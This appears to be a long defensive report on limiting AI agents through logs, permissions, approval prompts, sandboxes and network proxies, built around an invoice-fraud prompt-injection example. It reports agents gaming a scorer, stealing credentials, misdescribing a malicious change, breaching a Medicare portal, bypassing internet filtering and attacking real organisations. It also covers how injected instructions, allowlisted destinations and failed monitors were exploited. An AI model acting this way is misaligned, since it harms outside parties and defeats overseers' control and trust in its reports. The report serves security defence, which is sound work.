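The transcripts contained the agents' reasoning, the text that a model writes before it acts. METR relied on this reasoning to conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. But a model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its action.

METR's conclusion is still fairly credible. It fits what the agents did, since many had already decided that their tasks were impossible and spent days working on ways to trick the scorer. They also showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to look at it. The explanations they gave to others deserve less trust. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as innocuous, so a log that kept only such descriptions would have recorded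 a false reason for the change.

A better way to find the cause of an action is to change the suspected cause and run the agent again. Suppose the invoice agent wrote, "The supplier has updated its bank details, so I will use the new account." The manufacturer could run the agent 20 times on the stored invoice and 20 times on a copy without the hidden line. If the money goes to the account ending 9917 in 19 runs with the line and in none without it, the line caused the wrong payment, regardless of the explanation the model wrote. This test requires the original input and the same versions of the agent, model and skill, but the model may no longer be available. METR could not run the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident.

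### Records that nobody read

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not announce this until late September, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He said investigators did not believe the agent had accessed personal information.

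OpenAI had the relevant records all along. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, according to government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The team found the incident while reviewing past agent runs because of the Hugging Face attack, and the records might otherwise have gone unread for much longer.

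The records were detailed enough for OpenAI to describe what the agent had done on the server, including creating a small test file and reading it back. OpenAI also said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The reliability of that statement depends on how complete the company's own logs are. Australia's forensic investigation could provide an outside check.

OpenAI then waited another 29 days before emailing the Australian government at a public tip-off address. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. The government's own systems had failed to detect it, and Albanese said the investigation would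 ask why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI seems to have been slow to notice the Hugging Face attack as well. Unnamed people familiar with the investigation told iTnews, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over. The board had been active since 8 July, and agents had used similar boards in training since May.

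Reviewing agents' actions long afterwards is expensive. OpenAI is reviewing agent tests dating back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age reports that the review covers about 50 petabytes of material and costs more than US$500,000 a day. OpenAI has told over 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

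No team of people could read that much, so OpenAI uses AI models to help. METR also used AI models to analyze its transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, but was not very happy with the results. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the perspective of the agents they were reviewing. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attackers, and METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled it.

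Most companies have far fewer records to read. An opinion piece in Observer describes an insurer that lets an agent into production only if it has a log that a business leader can understand. The insurer is unnamed, so nobody can check how well this works. Such a log also has to be read, though a very simple program can do this for some mistakes. A program that compared the account in each new draft with the supplier's account on file would have flagged draft 881 at 09:02, more than two hours before the clerk released it.

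## How do permissions and human approval limit an agent?

In the trail for draft 881, the invoice agent stayed within its permissions and a clerk approved the result, but the company still paid a stranger €4,200. Permissions can prevent this kind of loss if they are narrow enough and a program other than the model enforces them. Human approval is a weaker limit because people who see many approval prompts tend to accept them without reading closely.

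### Whose rights does the agent use?

The manufacturer's invoice agent can log in to the accounting system as the clerk or use its own account. The clerk's login is quicker to set up, but she is allowed to release payments, so an agent using her login can release them too. If the agent has its own account, the company can let it draft payments but not release them. The company can also switch that account off without locking the clerk out.

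Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank told a webinar in November that agents dealing with government services should get their own time-limited credentials and never use a citizen's login, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*. This follows from least privilege, the principle of granting only the access a task needs, for only as long as the task needs it.

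But a separate account can let people do things through the agent that they aren't allowed to do themselves. Suppose an intern may read invoices but not create drafts. If anyone in the department can instruct the agent, the intern can ask it to draft a payment, and the accounting system will accept the draft because the agent has the right to create it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a program to misuse rights that they don't have themselves. The term is older than AI agents. In the standard example, a shared compiler (a program that translates code) has permission to write to a computer centre's billing file. A user without that permission tells the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrites the bills.

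Mondaq's commentary on China's agent rules describes the same thing with an administrator's agent that keeps a server's credentials in its memory. An ordinary user prompts it to use them to create an unauthorised account. Prompt injection also works this way. The fraudster has no rights in the manufacturer's accounting system but uses the agent's rights through a line of white text.

### The overlap of three sets of rights

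To stop the intern, the accounting system has to check the rights of the person asking as well as those of the agent. It can narrow things further by checking what the task requires. Let G be the set of actions that the agent's own grant permits, U the set that the user may take, and T the set that falls within the task. The agent's effective authority should be

E = G ∩ U ∩ T,

so the agent can take an action only if it is in all three sets. When the clerk asks the agent to process this morning's invoices, the sets might look like this:

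| Action | Agent's grant (G) | Clerk's rights (U) | Task (T) | In the overlap (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read this morning's invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read last year's invoices | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Look up a matching purchase order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Draft a payment to the account on file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Draft a payment to a new account | Yes | Yes | No | No |
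| Release a payment | No | Yes | No | No |
| Open personnel files on the agent's machine | Yes | No | No | No |

If the intern makes the same request, U no longer includes either kind of draft, so the agent can only read and compare. An overly generous grant also does less damage when the other two sets are narrow. The agent's machine may well hold personnel files that the agent should not open, but U excludes them because the clerk may not see them.

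Draft 881 went to a new account, so the overlap would have excluded it, but only if the accounting system distinguished between drafts by destination. Many systems would have a single "create drafts" right, which would have permitted draft 881.

G and U usually exist somewhere as settings. T is harder to determine, because the clerk typed one sentence and a program has to work out which actions it covers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents can stay within their permissions and still exceed the scope of the task. Governments haven't solved this either. Eichholtzer rated existing infrastructure as strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, but described the ability to confirm that a specific action falls within an agent's authority as "to be built".

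She also said a grant of authority should record whom the agent represents, who granted the authority, which acts it covers and up to what limit, how long it is valid, and whether the agent may pass it on. The same list would suit a company.

### Expiry and sub-agents

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. If the invoice agent works from nine to ten each morning, the company can issue it a token at nine that stops working at ten. Someone who finds the token in a log file at noon cannot use it, whereas a permanent password would work until somebody noticed the leak and changed it. Expiry does not stop an attack during the run, such as the one in the trail for draft 881, where 22 seconds passed between the agent fetching the email and creating the bad draft.

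Goswami argues that when an agent delegates part of a job to another agent (a sub-agent), the sub-agent should have less authority than the agent that delegates to it. For example, a sub-agent that extracts text from PDFs doesn't need access to the order database or the accounting system.

In Claude Code's "auto mode", a model reviews most actions instead of the user. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a parent agent running in this mode overrides the permission mode that a developer has set for a sub-agent. A developer who gave the sub-agent a stricter mode may therefore have less protection than the settings suggest.

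Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a sub-agent receives its parent's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so every task looks as if the user had authorised it. Anthropic's reviewing model therefore checks the task when the parent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with what the user asked for. It checks again when the sub-agent returns its results, in case the sub-agent was hijacked by something it read. The first check can refuse the task, but the second only attaches a warning.

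### Allow, ask and deny

Coding agents commonly let users write three kinds of rules. An "allow" rule lets an action run without approval, an "ask" rule requires a person to approve it first, and a "deny" rule blocks it. The manufacturer might allow the invoice agent to read invoices and look up orders, have it ask before drafting a payment to a new account, and deny it permission to release payments.

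Rules can conflict or leave gaps, so the program that applies them needs defaults. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a program that sits between an agent and its MCP tools. If several rules match an action, the program applies the strictest one, and if none matches, it asks the user. This is a sensible design because the user can then stop a harmful action that no rule anticipated.

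Rules are also easy to write too broadly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that as of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. It puts rules that allow any command at 5%, and rules that allow interpreters such as Python at another 43%. Allowing Python is nearly the same as allowing everything, because a Python script can delete files or send them to a stranger. Auto mode ignores these broad rules.

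In August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, while scripted runs still started in manual mode. A company whose policy assumes that Claude Code asks before each command should check whether it still does on the company's own machines.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June. They found that the commercial agents often made users choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that offered little transparency or control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser,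 gave them no way to set permissions for that browser.

### Why a written instruction is not a permission

A company could also write "never release a payment" in the agent's standing instructions, and the model would probably comply nearly always. But if the agent's account has permission to release payments, only the model's compliance prevents a release. If the accounting system refuses releases from that account, they are blocked regardless of the model's input or reasoning.

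According to Mondaq's commentary on approval steps, instructions may fail because the model drifts from them during a long task, other text in the prompt dilutes them, or an attacker overrides them. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared written rules with an enforced limit. He gave coding agents a 278-word rules file and turned off their permission prompts. Three of the agents faced four temptations he had built, including a forbidden route to a mock service and an instruction planted in text they had to read. In some runs, a gate (a filter with no model in it) blocked forbidden requests to the mock service.

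In 90 steps behind the gate, the agents tried to cross a boundary five times, three without the rules file and two with it. The gate blocked all five requests. In 45 runs with no gate and a neutral file of the same length, forbidden requests reached the service seven times. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, the gate was active at three of the four boundaries in the runs with the rules file, so the study can't show how well the file alone would have worked there.

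The file did seem to affect behaviour. In all five runs without it, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model used an access token it had found. With the file, it tried a token once, and the gate stopped it. Codex over-applied one of the written rules and added a feature the task had not asked for, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. So instructions are worth writing, but a company can't rely on them to limit an agent.

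### How often prompt injection succeeds

The most detailed recent figures come from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to test its own models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Trajectory Labs built 72 scenarios with hidden instructions, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused something irreversible outside the test, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud. Anthropic published these results in August:

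| Model and mode | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with full access | 19.03% |

Zero out of 720 is a good result, but the true rate could still be above zero. Each scenario ran ten times, so the attempts were not independent. If they had been, a true rate of up to about 0.4% would be consistent with the result. If the repeats added no information, there would be only 72 independent attempts, and the true rate could be as high as about 4%.

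The comparison with OpenAI also needs some caution because Anthropic paid for the test and decided to publish it. Trajectory Labs did tune the attacks against an older Claude model, which should, if anything, have put Anthropic at a disadvantage. OpenAI released a new version of its automatic review the week before publication, and Anthropic acknowledged that this could change the results. The test also left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions.

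Outsiders have run smaller tests. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) reports no observed unauthorised effect in 288 episodes of its own attacks on Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. In Dhuri's study, agents without a gate sent an access token to an address given in a planted instruction in 2 of 15 runs. Fifteen runs are far too few for a reliable rate, and he had switched off the vendors' prompts, but the result is a reason not to assume the problem has gone away.

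An attacker can also try more than once. If each malicious invoice had an independent 5.83% chance of success, a fraudster who sent 20 would have about a 70% chance of at least one working. That risk is much too high for a payments department to rely on the model alone.

### The Rule of Two and what it costs

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker who controls the untrusted content can then have the agent send the private data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned this warning into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session, unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it:

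- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes any change to a system. The invoice agent has all three properties, since it reads files from outsiders, sees suppliers' bank details and creates drafts. Under the rule, it needs supervision, which the clerk is supposed to provide.

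The manufacturer could remove one property instead, but each option has a drawback. It could accept invoices only from senders it trusts, but then someone has to process new suppliers by hand, and a fraudster may still take over a trusted supplier's mailbox. It could cut the agent off from the order database, but then the agent couldn't match invoices to orders, which is most of its job. Or it could stop the agent from creating drafts, but then the clerk would have to type in every payment. According to UT Austin's teaching slides, the task often requires one of the properties. For example, an agent that reviews code from strangers has to read untrusted content, so the company has to remove one of the other properties.

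Splitting the work between two sessions may take less effort. One session could read the PDF and return only an order number and an amount, in a fixed format. A second session, which never sees the PDF, could create the draft with the bank account on file. The hidden line about account 9917 could not then reach the draft, but an injected instruction could still alter the amount. A person would also have to handle every supplier who really has changed banks.

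Meta gives no figures for how much less useful its rule makes agents. It acknowledges that the rule fits some jobs badly, such as background processes where human approval is disruptive or ineffective. It also says the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a design that follows the rule can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

### Which actions should need approval?

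A company that asks for approval of everything will get little real review. Mondaq's commentary on approval steps suggests letting agents search public material or sort ordinary documents without approval, and requiring it only for actions that are hard to reverse, affect outsiders or involve sensitive data. For payments, it recommends approval from both the department concerned and finance, with a manager's approval above a set amount. It says the system should block certain actions outright, such as an agent deleting audit logs or raising its own permissions, so that nobody can approve them.

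The commentary also recommends that the approval prompt show what the agent is about to do, which data it will use, why, and whether the action can be undone. It recommends that each approval cover only one action, that an unanswered request count as refused, and that the system check that the action it carries out is the one the person approved. The clerk's screen for draft 881 only partly met the first recommendation, because it did not show that the new account number came from the text of a PDF.

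*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt did not give them enough information to decide, because it showed a command but not what the command would do to their files. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain any code.

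### Do people catch dangerous requests?

Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in its post on how it built auto mode, and 97% in its August announcement. A high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless, because if 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a careful reviewer will also accept 97. Anthropic's better evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are capable of saying no.

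Testing whether reviewers are paying attention requires showing them a request they should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor and told only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the real command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

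Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers caught only 6 that it had missed. Adding this kind of human review to auto mode would have raised the share of commands caught by less than one percentage point.

These numbers come from the company that sells auto mode. The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own code, and would probably have been more careful with their employer's production database. The fall from 17% to 5% may also be partly because people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts. Even so, 13.6% is so low that approval prompts could work several times better in real life and still miss many dangerous commands.

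Auto mode is also less reliable than the 89% figure suggests. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%. According to Anthropic, the reviewing model usually detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. That caveat is fair, but the test with paid testers raises doubts about how much careful review takes place.

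Independent research also suggests that routine approvals often get little scrutiny. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help, since 70% of developers aware of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of the rest. People who use agents more may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the link between awareness and approval without close review remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used agents. The developers were describing their own habits and were not a representative sample.

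Yan's experiment suggests that the number of prompts is only part of the problem. In it, 113 participants without a software background supervised an imaginary assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the participants had asked for, such as reading their bank transactions. One group approved each action individually, another decided only on the ten that a model passed on to them, and the last set its own "allow", "ask" or "never" rules in advance.

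People who decided on each action individually blocked about 60% of the unwanted actions. Those who had written their own rules saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but blocked about 20 percentage points less. They had set 81% of their rules to "ask", and when prompted, they approved two thirds of the unwanted actions. Writing the rules may have made them feel that the assistant was already under control, although Yan did not test this. In the other group, the model correctly referred all seven unwanted actions to participants, who then approved 46% of those requests. When an automatic reviewer refers an action to a person, blocking it therefore still depends on that person's answer.

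Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, possibly because they had fewer prompts and saw plain descriptions instead of commands, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. Nothing was at stake in Yan's simulation either, and Yan assigned some later participants to the rules group without randomisation.

A company can run its own version of Anthropic's test. The manufacturer could plant a fake draft with a wrong bank account among the clerk's real ones every couple of weeks, and have the accounting system cancel it if she releases it. If she catches 4 of 20, the approval step stops about a fifth of such errors, and the company should no longer rely on it. For companies that don't run such a test, Mondaq's commentary on approval steps suggests watching for approval rates close to 100% and very short decision times, which may mean review has become a formality.

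### Harm inside granted authority

An agent can also do harm without exceeding its permissions. This point appears in Internet Law Review's Chinese digest of an article by Landry Signé and Krala Yee Amezaga of the Brookings Institution, though the digest doesn't make clear whether the point comes from the original article. In the digest's example, an agent with permission to look up customer information links several records and infers something that should have stayed private. Stricter checks on each lookup would find nothing wrong, because each one is permitted. The company also cannot list in advance every route an agent might take. If it requires approval at every step, the agent saves little time. If it approves only the goal, it has to accept that the agent may reach it in an unexpected way.

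The objection is correct, and draft 881 is an example of it. But limits can still cap the damage when they fail to prevent it. Thoughtworks' *Real-world lessons in agentic authority and overreach*, a consultancy's article, recommends limits on which tools and destinations agents may use and on the size and speed of their transactions, and calls these controls crucial in defining the "operational blast radius". It offers no measurements, but the effect is easy to calculate. If an agent can draft at most n payments a day of at most c euros each, and the company notices the fraud after d working days, it can lose no more than

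n × c × d.

With 20 drafts a day of up to €5,000 each, and a supplier who complains after three weeks (15 working days), the manufacturer can lose at most €1.5 million. If it allows only one draft a day to a new account, for at most €1,000, a fraudster who needs a new account can take at most €15,000, even if the clerk approves every draft. Noticing the fraud after three working days instead of 15 would reduce this to €3,000.

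The same reasoning is less reassuring for information. A single permitted query might return every supplier's bank details, and the company can't recover them once they have left its systems. It could limit the agent to, say, 50 supplier records a day. But a limit like this wouldn't work in the digest's example, where two or three ordinary records may be enough to infer something private about a customer.

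## What do network limits, command limits and sandboxes prevent?

Network limits, command limits and sandboxes can keep an agent away from files and servers it does not need, even after someone has tricked the model, but they give much less protection to the ones it does need. They also depend on correct settings, and in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI discovered that agents they believed to be offline could reach the internet.

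A permission rule decides whether a tool call may start. Isolation, as Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* explains, restricts what a command can reach once it is running. The invoice agent needs both, because a person or a rule can approve the PDF script without knowing what the script will do. The manufacturer could set up six layers:

| Layer | Setting for the invoice agent | Where and when it applies |
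|---|---|---|
| File and process isolation | The PDF script can read one folder of invoices and write to one other folder | In the operating system, whenever a program opens a file |
| Network proxy | The PDF script has no network access, and the agent's other tools can reach only mail, orders, accounting and the model provider | In the proxy, at each connection |
| Command rules | The agent may run the PDF script and nothing else | In the harness, before a command starts |
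| Credentials outside the sandbox | The proxy holds the passwords and adds them to permitted requests | In the proxy, as a request leaves |
| Spending and rate limits | 30 turns per invoice and a daily budget | In the harness and at the model provider, before each model call |
| Stop control | An alert or the accounts manager ends the run and cancels the agent's access | Outside the sandbox, after someone or something notices a problem |

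### File and process isolation

To open a file, a program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which checks whether the program has permission. A sandbox makes the kernel apply stricter rules to a program and to any other program it starts. If those rules exclude personnel files, the kernel blocks the PDF script from opening one, whether the script is malicious, has a bug or is following an injected instruction.

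The same mechanism protects other running programs. IT Brief UK describes a command that would have killed every process an OpenAI model was allowed to terminate on its system if it had not timed out. In a well-isolated sandbox, such a command can kill only the processes inside the sandbox.

Some sandboxes are stronger than others. An ordinary container shares its kernel with the rest of the machine, so a flaw in that kernel may let a program out. A virtual machine has its own kernel, files and list of processes. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a lighter sandbox for Claude Code, whose users are mostly developers, and a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, whose users often can't judge whether a command is safe. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox determines whether each command runs inside it, so a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can cause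 a command to run outside the sandbox. Cowork's original design had no program that could grant such an exception.

Anthropic later moved Cowork's agent loop out of the virtual machine, because the whole product had been unusable when the virtual machine failed to start. It also moved out the MCP servers that run on the user's computer. Code that the agent runs stays inside the virtual machine, but its protection no longer covers those servers. Codex's sandbox does not cover MCP servers either.

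A sandbox also can't protect against code that runs before it takes effect. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code running an attacker's code from a folder before the user had agreed to trust that folder. Claude Code now waits for that agreement before processing the folder's settings.

A sandbox needs to isolate both files and the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* points out that an agent with open network access can send out any secret it can read, while an agent with unrestricted file access can escape the sandbox and gain network access. Even with both limits, an injected instruction can make the agent corrupt files in any folder it is allowed to write to.

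### The network proxy

A network proxy is a program that makes connections on the agent's behalf. The sandbox blocks all other routes out, so the agent's tools can reach a server only through the proxy, which opens a connection only if the server's name is on its allowlist. If the fraudster's invoice contains an instruction to send the supplier list to a website that isn't on the allowlist, the connection fails even if the model follows the instruction.

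The fraudster could instead use a destination on the list. Outside researchers showed Anthropic how this could work in Cowork, which has to contact Anthropic's own servers to function. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was approved.

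Anthropic concluded that allowlisting a destination gives the agent access to every function it can reach there, including uploads to strangers' accounts. The company changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the session's own token, so a request with an attacker's key now fails.

The invoice agent's riskiest destination is probably the mail provider, because an agent that can send email can send the supplier list to anyone. The proxy should allow requests that read messages and block those that send them. To do this, it must be able to inspect what a request does as well as where it is going. The July version of MCP makes this easier.

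The allowlist also has to include the model provider, unless the company runs its own model. Anthropic notes that Claude Code sends prompts and the files Claude reads to the provider, with or without a sandbox. A company therefore can't rely on a sandbox to keep suppliers' bank details inside its network if Claude Code reads them.

### Command rules

Before a command runs, command rules compare its text with a list of allowed or denied commands. An example in Inventive HQ's *How to manage permissions and sandboxing* allows a few commands that inspect code and denies others that download files, open remote connections or take administrator rights.

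A denylist fails if its author forgets a single way of doing the forbidden thing, and most computers offer many. An allowlist fails more safely, since a forgotten command only causes an interruption. But an allowlist can't see inside a command that it permits. The difference is clearest when the agent tries to send a supplier file to a stranger:

| What the agent runs | Denylist of common download tools | Allowlist with only the PDF script | Operating system blocks the network |
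|---|---|---|---|
| A common download tool | Blocked | Blocked | Starts, but cannot connect |
| A short Python program that does the same | Runs and sends the file | Blocked | Starts, but cannot connect |
| The PDF script, with a hidden step that sends the file | Runs and sends the file | Runs and sends the file | Starts, but cannot connect |

Rules about text are weaker because they depend on predicting what a program will do, whereas the operating system can block an action when the program attempts it. Better rules would not fully solve this, because Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science, implies that no method can tell for every program whether it will ever open a network connection. A checker can refuse every program it can't verify as harmless, but it will then refuse many harmless ones.

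Command rules are still useful where the operating system can't distinguish between two actions. For example, downloading code from a company's server and overwriting the code there may use the same permitted connection but require different commands.

### Credentials outside the sandbox

In February, a researcher at Anthropic tested what happens when an agent can read a password file by sending an employee a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The employee ran it in Claude Code. One step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts with the same prompt. Anthropic says the safeguards in the model were unlikely to catch this because the instruction came from the user.

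A network limit would have blocked the transfer, and keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would have left nothing to steal. Cowork keeps the user's credentials on the host computer and gives the virtual machine a token that has fewer rights and expires with the session. For the invoice agent, the proxy could add the accounting password to each request after it leaves the sandbox, so the agent could use the accounting system without seeing the password.

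Having a proxy add the password to requests prevents theft of the password but not its misuse. The proxy would have added it to the request for draft 881, as it would for any other draft.

### Spending and rate limits

A spending limit stops an agent that is stuck or that an attacker is keeping busy. Ma and colleagues cite two papers on attacks that use chains of tool calls to run up an agent's consumption. Costs can rise quickly in a long run because the harness sends the whole prompt again on every turn. If the prompt starts at *p* tokens and grows by *a* tokens a turn, the model reads this many tokens over *n* turns:

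*np* + *a* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

With *p* = 5,000 and *a* = 1,000, a run of 20 turns uses 290,000 tokens. A run of 200 turns uses 20.9 million, which is 72 times as many tokens for ten times as many turns. The bill may rise less steeply, because some harnesses shorten long prompts and some providers charge less for text they have recently processed.

A budget does little to distinguish harmful runs from harmless ones. The run that produced draft 881 called the model four times and used 26,000 tokens by the same formula, and processing an honest invoice would have used the same number. Rate limits, which cap how many requests an agent can make in a minute or a day, help more against bulk theft because they leave time for an alert to work.

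### Stop controls

A stop control has to run outside the sandbox, where the agent can't disable it. Killing the agent's process may not be enough, because a sub-agent or a second copy may still be working. The company should therefore cancel the agent's credentials too. Anthropic says an administrator can cancel the agent's credentials for a Cowork session without cancelling the user's own access.

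OpenAI's stop control failed on 20 September. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an agent in a training run had to find information about the author of a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it tried to contact a public chatbot. The proxy blocked that request, but the agent found a gap in another part of the network filtering. After a test question worked, it sent the chatbot 18 more questions.

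Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

OpenAI had announced a stricter rule a month earlier. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that monitoring had to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and that staff had to pause the run unless they could show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. The alert on 20 September came well within the limit, but the stop took about five times as long as the rule allowed. A company that has never rehearsed stopping an agent will probably be slow too.

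The invoice agent created draft 881 too quickly for anyone to stop it, but the clerk released the payment more than two and a half hours later. A stop control that also freezes unreleased drafts would have given the manufacturer that much time to act.

### Tests with an open network

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran agents with almost no network limits. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with seven models. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the cyber classifiers, filters that developers use to block misuse.

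In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions, though it says several came close to causing it.

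Those numbers are not a reliable failure rate for either model. The runs were not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and later agents reused accounts an earlier one had left behind. Some task descriptions also wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution. OpenAI adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet.

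The virtual machines protected AISI from the agents, none of which tried to break out or attack AISI's own systems. They did not protect outsiders, whom the agents could reach through a connection that AISI had deliberately left open. Willison was not at all surprised by what the agents did, but was surprised that there was no network sandbox.

AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert, much faster than OpenAI did in September. But the activity had begun on 25 July, and the alert came on 28 July from general security monitoring that was not designed to watch the exercise.

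*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests that Anthropic had intended to run offline. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left a connection open. In six runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations, mostly believing that these were part of the exercise. In one case, a malicious software package that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems.

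The earliest of these incidents was in April, but Anthropic discovered them only in July, when the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review 141,006 past runs. The two victims it had managed to contact had not noticed anything. Anthropic found incidents in six of the runs but does not report how many of the 141,006 had an open connection, so the share doesn't show how often agents misuse one.

Anthropic's list of measures that could have prevented the incidents includes checking all internet access paths beforehand. This takes little work. The manufacturer can run a small program inside the sandbox that tries to contact a website not on the allowlist, and refuse to start the agent if the program succeeds. This test would probably have missed the gap at OpenAI, because the proxy there did block the direct request.

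### What carries over to companies

Companies' agents will probably attack strangers less often than AISI's did, because companies normally use released models with their filters on and don't ask them to hack anything. Anthropic claims that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked its three incidents. That is plausible, but its report doesn't describe repeating the runs with those safeguards on. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also warns that research settings differ from customers' use, partly because models in development may not have finished their safety training.

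Agents have also crossed boundaries during ordinary work. The agent on 20 September was answering a search question, and the one that got into Australia's Medicare portal in June was researching medical spending. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a trial that is closer to how companies use agents than any hacking exercise. Staff tried a model built for long tasks and saw new kinds of failure that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access until it had better safeguards.

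Companies also face attackers, who were not involved in the three sets of incidents. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5 to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to earlier results. A limit outside the model doesn't weaken in this way when an attacker keeps rewording a request.

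Limits can have gaps their owners don't know about. After September, OpenAI had teams of its strongest models attack its own defences. It had already cut all but a few connections, which it kept for logging, metrics and authentication, services most companies need too. The attacking agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

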